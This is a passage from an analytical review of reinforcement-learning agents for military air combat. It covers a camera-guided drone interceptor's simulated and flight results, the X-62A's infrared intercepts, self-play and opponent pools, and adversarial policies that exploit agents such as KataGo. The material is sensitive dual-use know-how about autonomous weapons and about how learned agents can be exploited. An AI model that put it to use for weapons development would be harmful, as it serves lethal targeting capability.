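Slowing down is a reasonable response to losing the target, because the aircraft can turn more tightly and covers less ground while it has no new information. For the same sideways acceleration, flying 20% slower makes the turn radius 36% smaller. Van Hamersveld and colleagues report the change as an observation from their development work, in which they trained more than 120 policies. They changed both parts of the reward, so it is unclear which mattered more.

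They also acknowledge that the strong incentives to keep the target in view made the policy more robust to a poor camera but less effective at intercepting. As one alternative, they suggest rewarding an accurate estimate of the target's position and motion, which could let the drone turn away from the target when another view would be more informative. They have not tested this.

### Weaknesses in simulation

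In simulation, the policy intercepted its target in 83.3% of tail chases, 47.2% of approaches at 45 degrees and 57.6% of head-on approaches. Each figure comes from 144 attempts, so chance could shift it by six to eight percentage points either way. Chance could explain the difference between the 45-degree and head-on rates, but the tail-chase rate is higher than both by far too much to be luck.

Two hand-designed rules support the idea that pointing at the target is a poor tactic outside a tail chase. Pure pursuit, which only points at the target, succeeded in only 29.2% of the 45-degree approaches and 34.0% of the head-on ones. Proportional navigation, which aims ahead of the target, was least affected by the direction of approach. It did better than the trained policy at 45 degrees and about as well head-on.

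The trained policy intercepted 78% of targets that accelerated hard, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. Against the fastest straight-flying targets, pure pursuit succeeded 91.8% of the time and the trained policy 70.2%. Van Hamersveld and colleagues explain that a fast target reduces the closing speed in a tail chase, which gives pure pursuit more time to aim precisely. The speeds of those targets were also partly outside the range on which the policy had trained.

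To find out how much the camera mattered, the team repeated the tests with an ideal camera that had a very wide view and never missed a target within it. The trained policy did better with this camera, and its success rate fell much more slowly as the tasks became harder, so limited sensing had caused a substantial share of its failures. Still, on all but the hardest tasks, the policy with the imperfect camera did at least as well as the hand-designed rules with the ideal one.

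When it started farther from the target, the trained policy still succeeded in 82% of attempts, but in a small share it lost control of the aircraft. Van Hamersveld and colleagues attribute the loss of control to distance estimates far outside the training range. The hand-designed rules mostly failed by losing sight of the target instead.

An error in the training simulator complicates all these results. It made turning about twice as hard as it should have been, and the team found it only after the flight tests. They then corrected the simulator and ran the tests described above with the same policy. The policy had done better in the faulty simulator, so some of its weakness in the corrected one may come from the change in dynamics rather than from the camera or the reward. The policy still flew the real aircraft, which suggests that it tolerated a large modelling error, perhaps helped by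 domain randomisation.

### Successes and failures in flight

The same policy flew against virtual and real targets:

| Target | Source of the target's image | Successful attempts | Other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, virtual | Calculated from satellite positioning | 5 of 6 | Turned away once |
| Moving, virtual | Calculated from satellite positioning | 4 of 8 | Two near misses; turned away twice |
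| Real drone | Camera | 3 of 6 | Chased a false target once; two not explained |

With virtual targets there were no missed or false detections, but the calculated image went through the same filter as the camera's detections, so the distance estimate could still be bad.

This probably happened in the two attempts in which the drone turned away from the moving target. The drone also reduced its throttle, as it did in simulation after losing a target. In the failed attempt against the stationary target, it turned away about 70 metres short and reduced its throttle in the same way. The team did not record the filter's output on that flight, so the throttle is the main evidence that the drone had lost the target.

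In two of the five successes against the stationary target, the pilot switched the policy off just before the drone reached the target, and the drone flew through it without further input from the pilot. When the policy remained in control after a success, the drone turned sharply to bring the target back into view. Engagements in training had ended at interception, so the policy had not been trained for what came next.

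Against the moving target, the closest pass was at 0.3 metres, and the two near misses were at 5.6 and 7.3 metres. One near miss was fully head-on and the other started nearly head-on. Another nearly head-on start led to a pass at 0.8 metres, and an approach from the side led to one at 1.3 metres. Two of these four approaches from the front or side therefore succeeded, which is close to the simulated rates. But four attempts are very few, and a policy with the 83.3% success rate of the simulated tail chases would still succeed in two or fewer of four about 13% of the time.

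The drone's rudder swung constantly from side to side, and the swings became smaller as the estimated distance fell. When the team gave the policy false distances, the size of the swings followed the false values regardless of the real distance. An error in the estimate can therefore change how the aircraft flies as well as where it goes.

The published reward does not explain why the rudder moved like this, and the team never found the cause. One theory was that the policy had learned to weave to judge distance from different angles, but the movement continued unchanged with an ideal camera, when the position estimates were already almost exact. Other tests counted against the theories that the policy was searching for lost targets or slowing the aircraft down.

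Unlike the virtual targets, the real target drone had to be found and tracked. A human operator first pointed the interceptor towards the target and confirmed a detection on the video feed, so the flights did not test whether the system could find a target by itself. The target's pilot made evasive movements, which made this test harder than those with virtual targets on fixed courses.

Success was also defined more loosely for the real target. The team could not directly check the 3-metre standard used for the moving virtual target, because the real target's flight log became corrupted soon after launch. The team instead estimated the distances from video, at about 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres in the three successes. The true closest distances were probably smaller in at least the last two, because the interceptor went on to fly underneath the target. Still, the measurements do not show that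 any of the three met the 3-metre standard, so the success rates with virtual and real targets are not directly comparable.

The interceptor once chased a bird or another aircraft, which its training helps explain. The training had included gaps in detection but no false detections, and the policy could not tell one kind of object from another. Six seconds into the attempt, the camera had detected nothing for 3.7 seconds, but the drone kept flying normally towards the filter's estimate. It did not reduce its throttle, because the estimate still looked like an approaching target.

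The drone's ability to continue without detections helped in another attempt. The estimated distance rose from 12 metres to 54 and then fell to 4, possibly because the detector had picked up something other than the target. The camera also lost the target for at least 1.7 seconds. The drone then found the real target and intercepted it. Tolerance for missing data allowed this recovery but also prolonged the chase of a false target, so more training with detection gaps would not necessarily fix both problems.

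Some earlier failures occurred because the interceptor's computer received data about the aircraft's own motion much less often than in training. At ten updates a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 degrees per second can be 6 degrees away from its last reported attitude. This error affects control directly and can also shift the target's estimated position, because the software needs the aircraft's attitude to work out where the camera is pointing. Van Hamersveld and colleagues call matching the update rate to the one used in training one of their key insights.

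Another input that failed in flight was the time since the start of the engagement, which an earlier version of the policy received. The software ran continuously while the operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so this number, though correct, soon became much larger than in training, and the drone behaved unpredictably. The team removed the input, which had not been helping the policy anyway.

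The team tested the pure pursuit and proportional navigation rules only in simulation, so it is unknown whether the trained policy would keep its advantage over them against manoeuvring targets with real sensors.

### Infrared intercepts with the X-62A

Fighter tests had mostly avoided the sensing problem. The manager of the Air Combat Evolution programme told The War Zone that the X-62A and a crewed F-16 were to send each other their positions and motion by data link during their dogfights. The Air Force later disclosed that the two aircraft had exchanged data throughout, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. The agent was flying against a real aircraft that transmitted its own position, which an enemy would not do.

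New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers usually simulate sensor data so that they can work on one problem at a time. Sharing positions also makes it safer for two aircraft to fly close together. But tests done this way don't show whether the agent's tactics would work if it had to track the opponent itself.

In April 2026, the HAVE HEAT project tested part of this transfer by giving an agent data from a real sensor. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects and tracks aircraft by their heat. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), which made the pod and the agent, the pod tracked a real T-38 training jet and sent data to the agent, which flew the X-62A into a position to intercept. The agent carried out 27 such intercepts in eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live,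 AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) contrasts the project with earlier tests that relied heavily on simulated sensor data. Those tests included Lockheed Martin's Have Remy flights, in which the agents evaded simulated missiles.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, test wing spokesman Chase Kohler said that human operators had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, while in HAVE HEAT the AI did so itself. It is unclear how the work was divided between the pod and the agent. If the pod's software found the T-38 and supplied a finished track, the agent did not have to interpret infrared images. Its task would still have been harder than with exact simulated data, because the track could be late or inaccurate.

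HAVE HEAT is good evidence that an agent can use a real sensor to guide a fighter towards a real aircraft. It is much weaker evidence of how reliable the agent is, because neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force has published the number of failed attempts. If the agent's 27 successes came from 27 attempts, its long-run success rate would very likely be at least 89%. If they came from 54 attempts, the observed rate would be 50%.

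The developers have also not published how the T-38 manoeuvred or whether its pilot tried to escape. A target flying straight is easier to predict when the sensor briefly loses it. They have not disclosed any use of countermeasures such as flares, which create false heat sources and could cause an infrared sensor to make the same kind of mistake as when the small interceptor chased a bird or aircraft. The starting distances and the definition of a successful intercept are also unknown. Reaching an intercept position may require much less precision than keeping an opponent within a one-degree gun cone.

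Lockheed Martin has not disclosed how it trained the agent either. The company credits a system called "Supermassive", which it uses to generate agents, and reports that integration and ground testing took three months. It has not said whether the tactics came from reinforcement learning, what the reward was, or what sensor errors, if any, the training included. We therefore can't tell from HAVE HEAT whether a reward for keeping the target in view would produce tail chases in a fighter, as it did in the small interceptor.

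Infrared sensors are useful in combat because they don't emit signals that would warn the target and aren't affected by radio jamming. However, a single infrared sensor, like a single camera, doesn't measure distance directly. Two sensors in different places can determine it from the difference between their lines of sight. *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Legion IRST Networking with Pod-to-Pod Data Link* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a separate demonstration in which two pods shared tracking data, which improved the tracks and allowed almost instant distance estimates. No account of HAVE HEAT explains how the agent obtained the T-38's distance.

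The X-62A will soon have a radar, which measures distance directly. Kohler identifies it as RTX's PhantomStrike in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that installation, ground tests and some limited flights should be complete by the end of 2026, with more elaborate tests in early 2027. Comparing the same agent's intercepts with radar, with infrared and with data sent by the target would show how much each kind of sensing error worsens its performance.

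## Transfer to unfamiliar opponents

A simulated opponent is part of the agent's training environment, much like drag or engine thrust, because it helps determine the result of each of the agent's actions. Let J(π, μ) be the expected total reward of a policy π against an opponent μ. If μ stays fixed, training adjusts π to maximise J(π, μ), and the policy that does so is the best reply to that opponent. This objective doesn't favour tactics that would also work against other opponents.

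An agent's best tactic often depends on its opponent's particular faults. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, trained quadcopters to chase and evade each other, with the pursuer trying to keep the evader in view. One scripted pursuer always turned directly towards its target. The trained evader dashed behind it, slowed down until the pursuer began to turn, then circled to stay out of view. This worked because the pursuer turned late. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) concludes that its agent learned to exploit an altitude-protection rule in the opponent's program in simulated dogfights.

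If the opponent is also learning, data from past engagements soon goes out of date. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that SAC, which trains repeatedly on stored engagements, performed worst of three training algorithms. The paper suggests that the stored data may have contained outdated opponent behaviour. This isn't a general defect of SAC, since Pope and colleagues used it for PHANG-MAN.

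### How self-play can go round in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play. Version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 trains against it and learns to play paper, version 3 learns scissors, and version 4 learns rock again. Each new version beats the previous one in every game, yet version 4 is no better than version 1.

Keeping the old versions as training opponents reduces the problem. Suppose the pool contains four versions that play rock, three that play paper and three that play scissors. Against a random member of the pool, the average scores are:

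- rock: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- paper: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- scissors: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

In a game of rock-paper-scissors, if most versions of the agent in the pool play rock, the next version learns to play paper and joins the pool. Repeating this keeps the pool fairly balanced. Researchers call the method fictitious self-play. In the prioritised form, the agent meets difficult opponents more often.

But the newest version still plays only paper, so it loses every game to scissors. Its exploitability, meaning how much an opponent who knows its strategy can gain above the fair result of zero, is 1. Playing as a randomly chosen member of the original pool has an exploitability of only 0.1, and playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. The newest policy can therefore be exploited even when the pool is balanced. A neural network can randomise its actions, but training it to beat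 a fixed pool does not reward it for mixing them in the right proportions.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes PSRO, a method that trains a population of policies and provably reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof requires each new policy to be an exact best response and the mixture of policies to be an exact equilibrium of the game played among the population. Neural network training finds only approximate best responses, so the guarantee doesn't extend to air combat agents.

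Drone experiments show similar cycles. In one-against-one simulations by Gavin and colleagues, the pursuer learned to catch a predictable evader, failed when the evader learned to fly fast, and then found another way to catch it. This happened several times before the learning curves levelled off, which the researchers took as a sign that the two policies were approaching an equilibrium.

The result with a hovering target counts against that interpretation. At the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the evader could not do better by hovering. Yet the pursuer caught the trained evader about three times as often as a hovering one. The game was not exactly zero-sum, because the rewards also included penalties for crashes and for flying near the walls, but such a large gap suggests that the pursuer was still easy to exploit.

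Tang and colleagues found a different failure when each side trained only against the other's latest version. Performance swung back and forth at first, but eventually the pursuer kept the evader in view more than 90% of the time in every training run. The evader had stopped finding ways to escape, which also left the pursuer with little more to learn. Training against pools of earlier versions prevented this.

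### Opponent pools for fighter agents

PHANG-MAN trained against thirty opponents as well as itself. Pope and colleagues first trained it against easy scripted opponents and added harder ones once its win-loss ratio passed a threshold. The harder opponents included earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, its individual flying policies, and agents that imitated rival teams.

After 100 engagements against each opponent, the software began choosing opponents based on recent results, so difficult ones appeared more often. Each opponent's share stayed between 0.2% and 11.7%, compared with about 3% if all had appeared equally. These limits prevented any one difficult opponent from dominating training and guaranteed some practice against easy ones, though only about 40 engagements in every 20,000.

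Pope and colleagues found that the flying policies' performance depended on both the opponent and the starting position, and that no policy was best in every case. In their results, the conservative shooter won an average of 28 games out of 100 against the most aggressive agents and 22 against the most defensive ones, while the aggressive shooter won 19 and 22. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and one agent belongs to both groups. The evidence that the best policy depends on the starting position is more persuasive, because it fits how each policy was trained.

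This sensitivity is a reason to have several policies and switch between them. The policy selector won at least as often as the best single flying policy against every opponent tested, and considerably more often against many of them. It also used the policies in different proportions depending on whether it faced an opponent that moved at random or a copy of itself. The published design gives the selector no memory of earlier engagements, so it can respond only to what an opponent does in the current fight.

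Heron Systems used a larger and more varied league. Ben Bell told Aviation Week that Falco trained for about five weeks against 102 agents, which had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. He credited the league with making Falco robust enough to beat every opponent it met. That is plausible, but Heron has not published a comparison with a smaller league, and Falco's aim and tolerance for risk also helped it win.

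Shield AI describes an evolving league in which its best agents face increasingly capable opponents. The company has not published the size of the league, how often weaker opponents return, or whether it keeps any opponents out of training for use in tests. It required a kill rate of more than 90% before live flight but did not report that agents achieved it. If they did so against opponents from their own league, that is weak evidence of how they would do against outsiders. After flights, Shield AI's engineers and test pilots discussed how well agents had responded to the adversary's unpredictable movements, but the company has not published their conclusions.

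### How much performance falls

Developers often test agents against opponents they built themselves. For example, the final attack policy in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* fought the version from the previous stage of training. The final policy won 64% of engagements in the F-16 and lost 15%. This shows that the last stage of training helped, but a new version can beat its predecessor every time without getting better overall, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches from always playing rock to always playing paper.

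Pope and colleagues' 300-game evaluation had a similar limitation. The three opponents were an early version of PHANG-MAN and its two shooters, chosen because they resembled earlier versions of rival agents. PHANG-MAN won 64% of those games, but only 4 of 20 against Falco in the final. Unfamiliarity may partly explain the drop, but Falco was also a stronger opponent. PHANG-MAN beat enough of the other teams' agents to finish second, so its training transferred to some unfamiliar opponents.

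To separate unfamiliarity from strength, researchers can check whether a policy with different training beats the same opponent. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide such a comparison. They simulated three net-carrying quadcopters chasing a fourth, and ran 10,000 episodes for each pairing. The pursuers below used the same kind of control commands but trained against different evaders. The figures are the percentages of episodes in which they caught each evader:

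| Pursuers' training | Scripted evader | Evader trained against scripted pursuers | Evader from ordinary self-play | Evader from prioritised pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader only | 65.2% | 43.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Self-play against latest evader | 69.3% | 62.5% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Self-play with a prioritised pool | 88.1% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Pursuers trained only against the scripted evader caught it 65.2% of the time, but caught the evader from the prioritised pool only 3.5% of the time. Pursuers from the prioritised pool caught that same evader in 88.4% of episodes, so most of the drop is due to what the first group had learned, not the limits of their aircraft.

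Most of the pursuers' failures were crashes. A pursuer crashed in 11.9% of episodes against the scripted evader and in 84.3% against the pool-trained one. The pool-trained evader survived the full ten seconds in only 11.9% of episodes. Its training did not reward it for making a pursuer crash, but its agile flying probably drew the pursuers into situations where they had not learned to fly safely. An unfamiliar opponent can therefore cause what looks like a control problem, even when the physics is unchanged.

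The prioritised pool gave difficult opponents more weight. Half the episodes were against the latest opponent. In the rest, the chance of meeting an older one was proportional to (1 − *x*)², where *x* was the agent's score against it, from 0 to 1. With three older opponents and scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the hardest appears in about 76% of the episodes against older opponents and the easiest in about 1%.

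The pool-trained pursuers caught one evader 88.4% of the time, but they had trained with it, so that figure does not measure transfer. They also did well against evaders they had not trained with. Their lowest catch rate was 76.9%, against an evader that commanded velocity instead of thrust and rotation rates, and that evader crashed by itself in another 14.3% of episodes. However, none of these evaders had trained specifically to beat the finished pursuers.

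Tang and colleagues report that prioritised sampling made their agents better against sophisticated opponents but slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted ones. Their results table and text are hard to reconcile, so the size of this trade-off is uncertain. They also flew two real quadcopters against each other, and the evader reproduced its move behind the pursuer and its rapid side-to-side dodging. They published no success rates for these flights.

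Few comparable figures exist for fighters. Liu and colleagues trained agents to fight with missiles, and the agents' average win rate against agents trained by other methods was 17 percentage points below their peak in training. This gap overstates the effect of unfamiliarity because it compares an average with a peak, and it does so even more if the outside agents were stronger than the training opponents.

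*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* changed its scripted opponent's rules to create eight unseen strategies and tested the agent against them from 400 random starting situations. The agent did well overall against every strategy, but its performance "dramatically declined" under some conditions. Performance depended most on whether the opponent had its altitude-protection rule. Removing a rule that the agent has learned to exploit is a particularly useful test because it can distinguish general skill from a trick that works on one opponent.

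*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* added a policy to its opponent pool only if the policy still won often enough against the original rule-based agent. This test guards against policies forgetting how to beat that agent, but it doesn't measure how well they perform against unfamiliar opponents.

### What contests with people can show

Falco and PHANG-MAN learned from artificial opponents, and each beat a human pilot 5–0, so their tactics transferred to at least one unfamiliar kind of opponent. It is much less clear how they would have done if the pilots had been able to practise.

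Falco's five engagements lasted about ten minutes in total. The rules barred agents from learning during the event, so only the pilot, Banger, could adapt. Sandboxx News reported that his change of tactics in the fifth engagement seemed only to delay his defeat. This is some evidence of robustness, but Banger fought near the hard deck, which tested a weakness that Heron's engineers already knew about.

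If a pilot has a 5% chance of discovering an agent's weakness in any one engagement, the pilot has a 77% chance of missing it in five engagements but only an 8% chance of missing it in 50. Once the pilot has found the weakness, they can exploit it repeatedly if the agent can't learn. A short contest therefore can't show how the agent would do against the same pilots a month later.

*Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat* (2025) reports that an agent trained by self-play won, on average, more than 75% of its simulated fights against people. Readers can't tell from an average whether the people improved with practice, or whether one of them found a reliable way to win. Listing each person's results in the order of play would help answer both questions.

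The X-62A's fights against a crewed F-16 could have provided better evidence, but officials withheld the score for "national security reasons" (Defense One, 2024). They said the purpose of the fights was to show that they could test such agents safely (Defense News, *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024). The pilots on board also switched between agents with different capabilities, so a single score would have combined results from several policies.

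### Opponents trained to beat one agent

The strongest evidence that a very capable agent can have a serious hidden weakness comes from other games. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) froze agents trained by self-play, then trained new opponents to beat them. These opponents could not alter the agents' inputs directly, but their behavior gave the agents unusual observations that disrupted the agents' networks. Further training protected an agent from one such opponent, but repeating the method produced another that could beat it.

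A combat agent's inputs include the enemy aircraft's position, speed and attitude, so the enemy pilot controls part of what the agent observes. The pilot might make the agent respond badly by flying in ways that were absent from its training, even if the same flying would be a poor tactic against a person.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the most effective attacks, KataGo fails to protect a ring-shaped group of stones until the attacker can capture it.

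Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. The original attacker no longer won any games, but after further training it won 92% against the defended program. This took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program rarely lost to attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker won 81% of games with less than 5% of the program's training computation.
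- They replaced the program's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. The new program was also vulnerable to ring-shaped attacks.

Letting the Go program search further ahead partly protected it. After the nine rounds of training, the last attacker won 42% of games against the program's deepest tested search, compared with up to 90% in easier conditions. Heron trained Falco without a model to predict how a fight would develop, so Falco could not have used this kind of search.

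Agents trained against a league of opponents can still be exploited by attackers trained to beat them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained attackers against frozen agents in a competitive two-player game, and the attackers succeeded about 94% of the time against league-trained agents. League training and similar methods generally made agents harder to exploit than training without a learning opponent. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker may exist.

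In a small aerial example from Gavin and Bronz, scripted pursuers caught a scripted evader 50.9% of the time, but caught an evader trained specifically against them only 2.4% of the time. The trained evader did not generalize well, since the pool-trained pursuers caught it in 91.3% of episodes. Because the exploited pursuers were scripted, the result doesn't show that a learned fighter agent would be equally vulnerable.

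The main reply is that an enemy in real combat would have few chances to probe an agent. Tseng and colleagues' attackers could run the target's network on any position and play against it as often as they needed. One attacker needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor to win 60% of its games at a moderate search setting. An enemy air force would not normally have a copy of the network and might lose an aircraft in every failed experiment. The agent's developers could also change the policy between flights.

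This is a good argument against expecting an enemy to find a tailored attack in its first few engagements. It is weaker for an agent that flies on many aircraft throughout a long war, because an attack discovered once could work against all of them. An enemy could also practise against a substitute agent. Wang and colleagues' attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Frequent updates to the agent might not be enough to stop such attacks. The last attacker from Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds could beat the latest version of the defended program and every earlier one.

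Attacks may transfer less well between combat agents. PHANG-MAN and Falco trained for the same aircraft and contest but fought very differently, so a trick that beats one might fail against the other. In flight, an attacker also has to set up the trick with imperfect information and without being shot down first. No published study appears to have measured how much these difficulties protect an agent.

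Researchers could measure in simulation how much limited access protects a combat agent by freezing the agent and giving attackers different numbers of practice engagements against it, such as 10, 100 and 10,000. They could then test attackers that had practised only against a substitute. Limited access would offer real protection if attackers still could not beat the agent after 10,000 engagements, but little if they needed only a few dozen or could learn to beat it by practising on a substitute.
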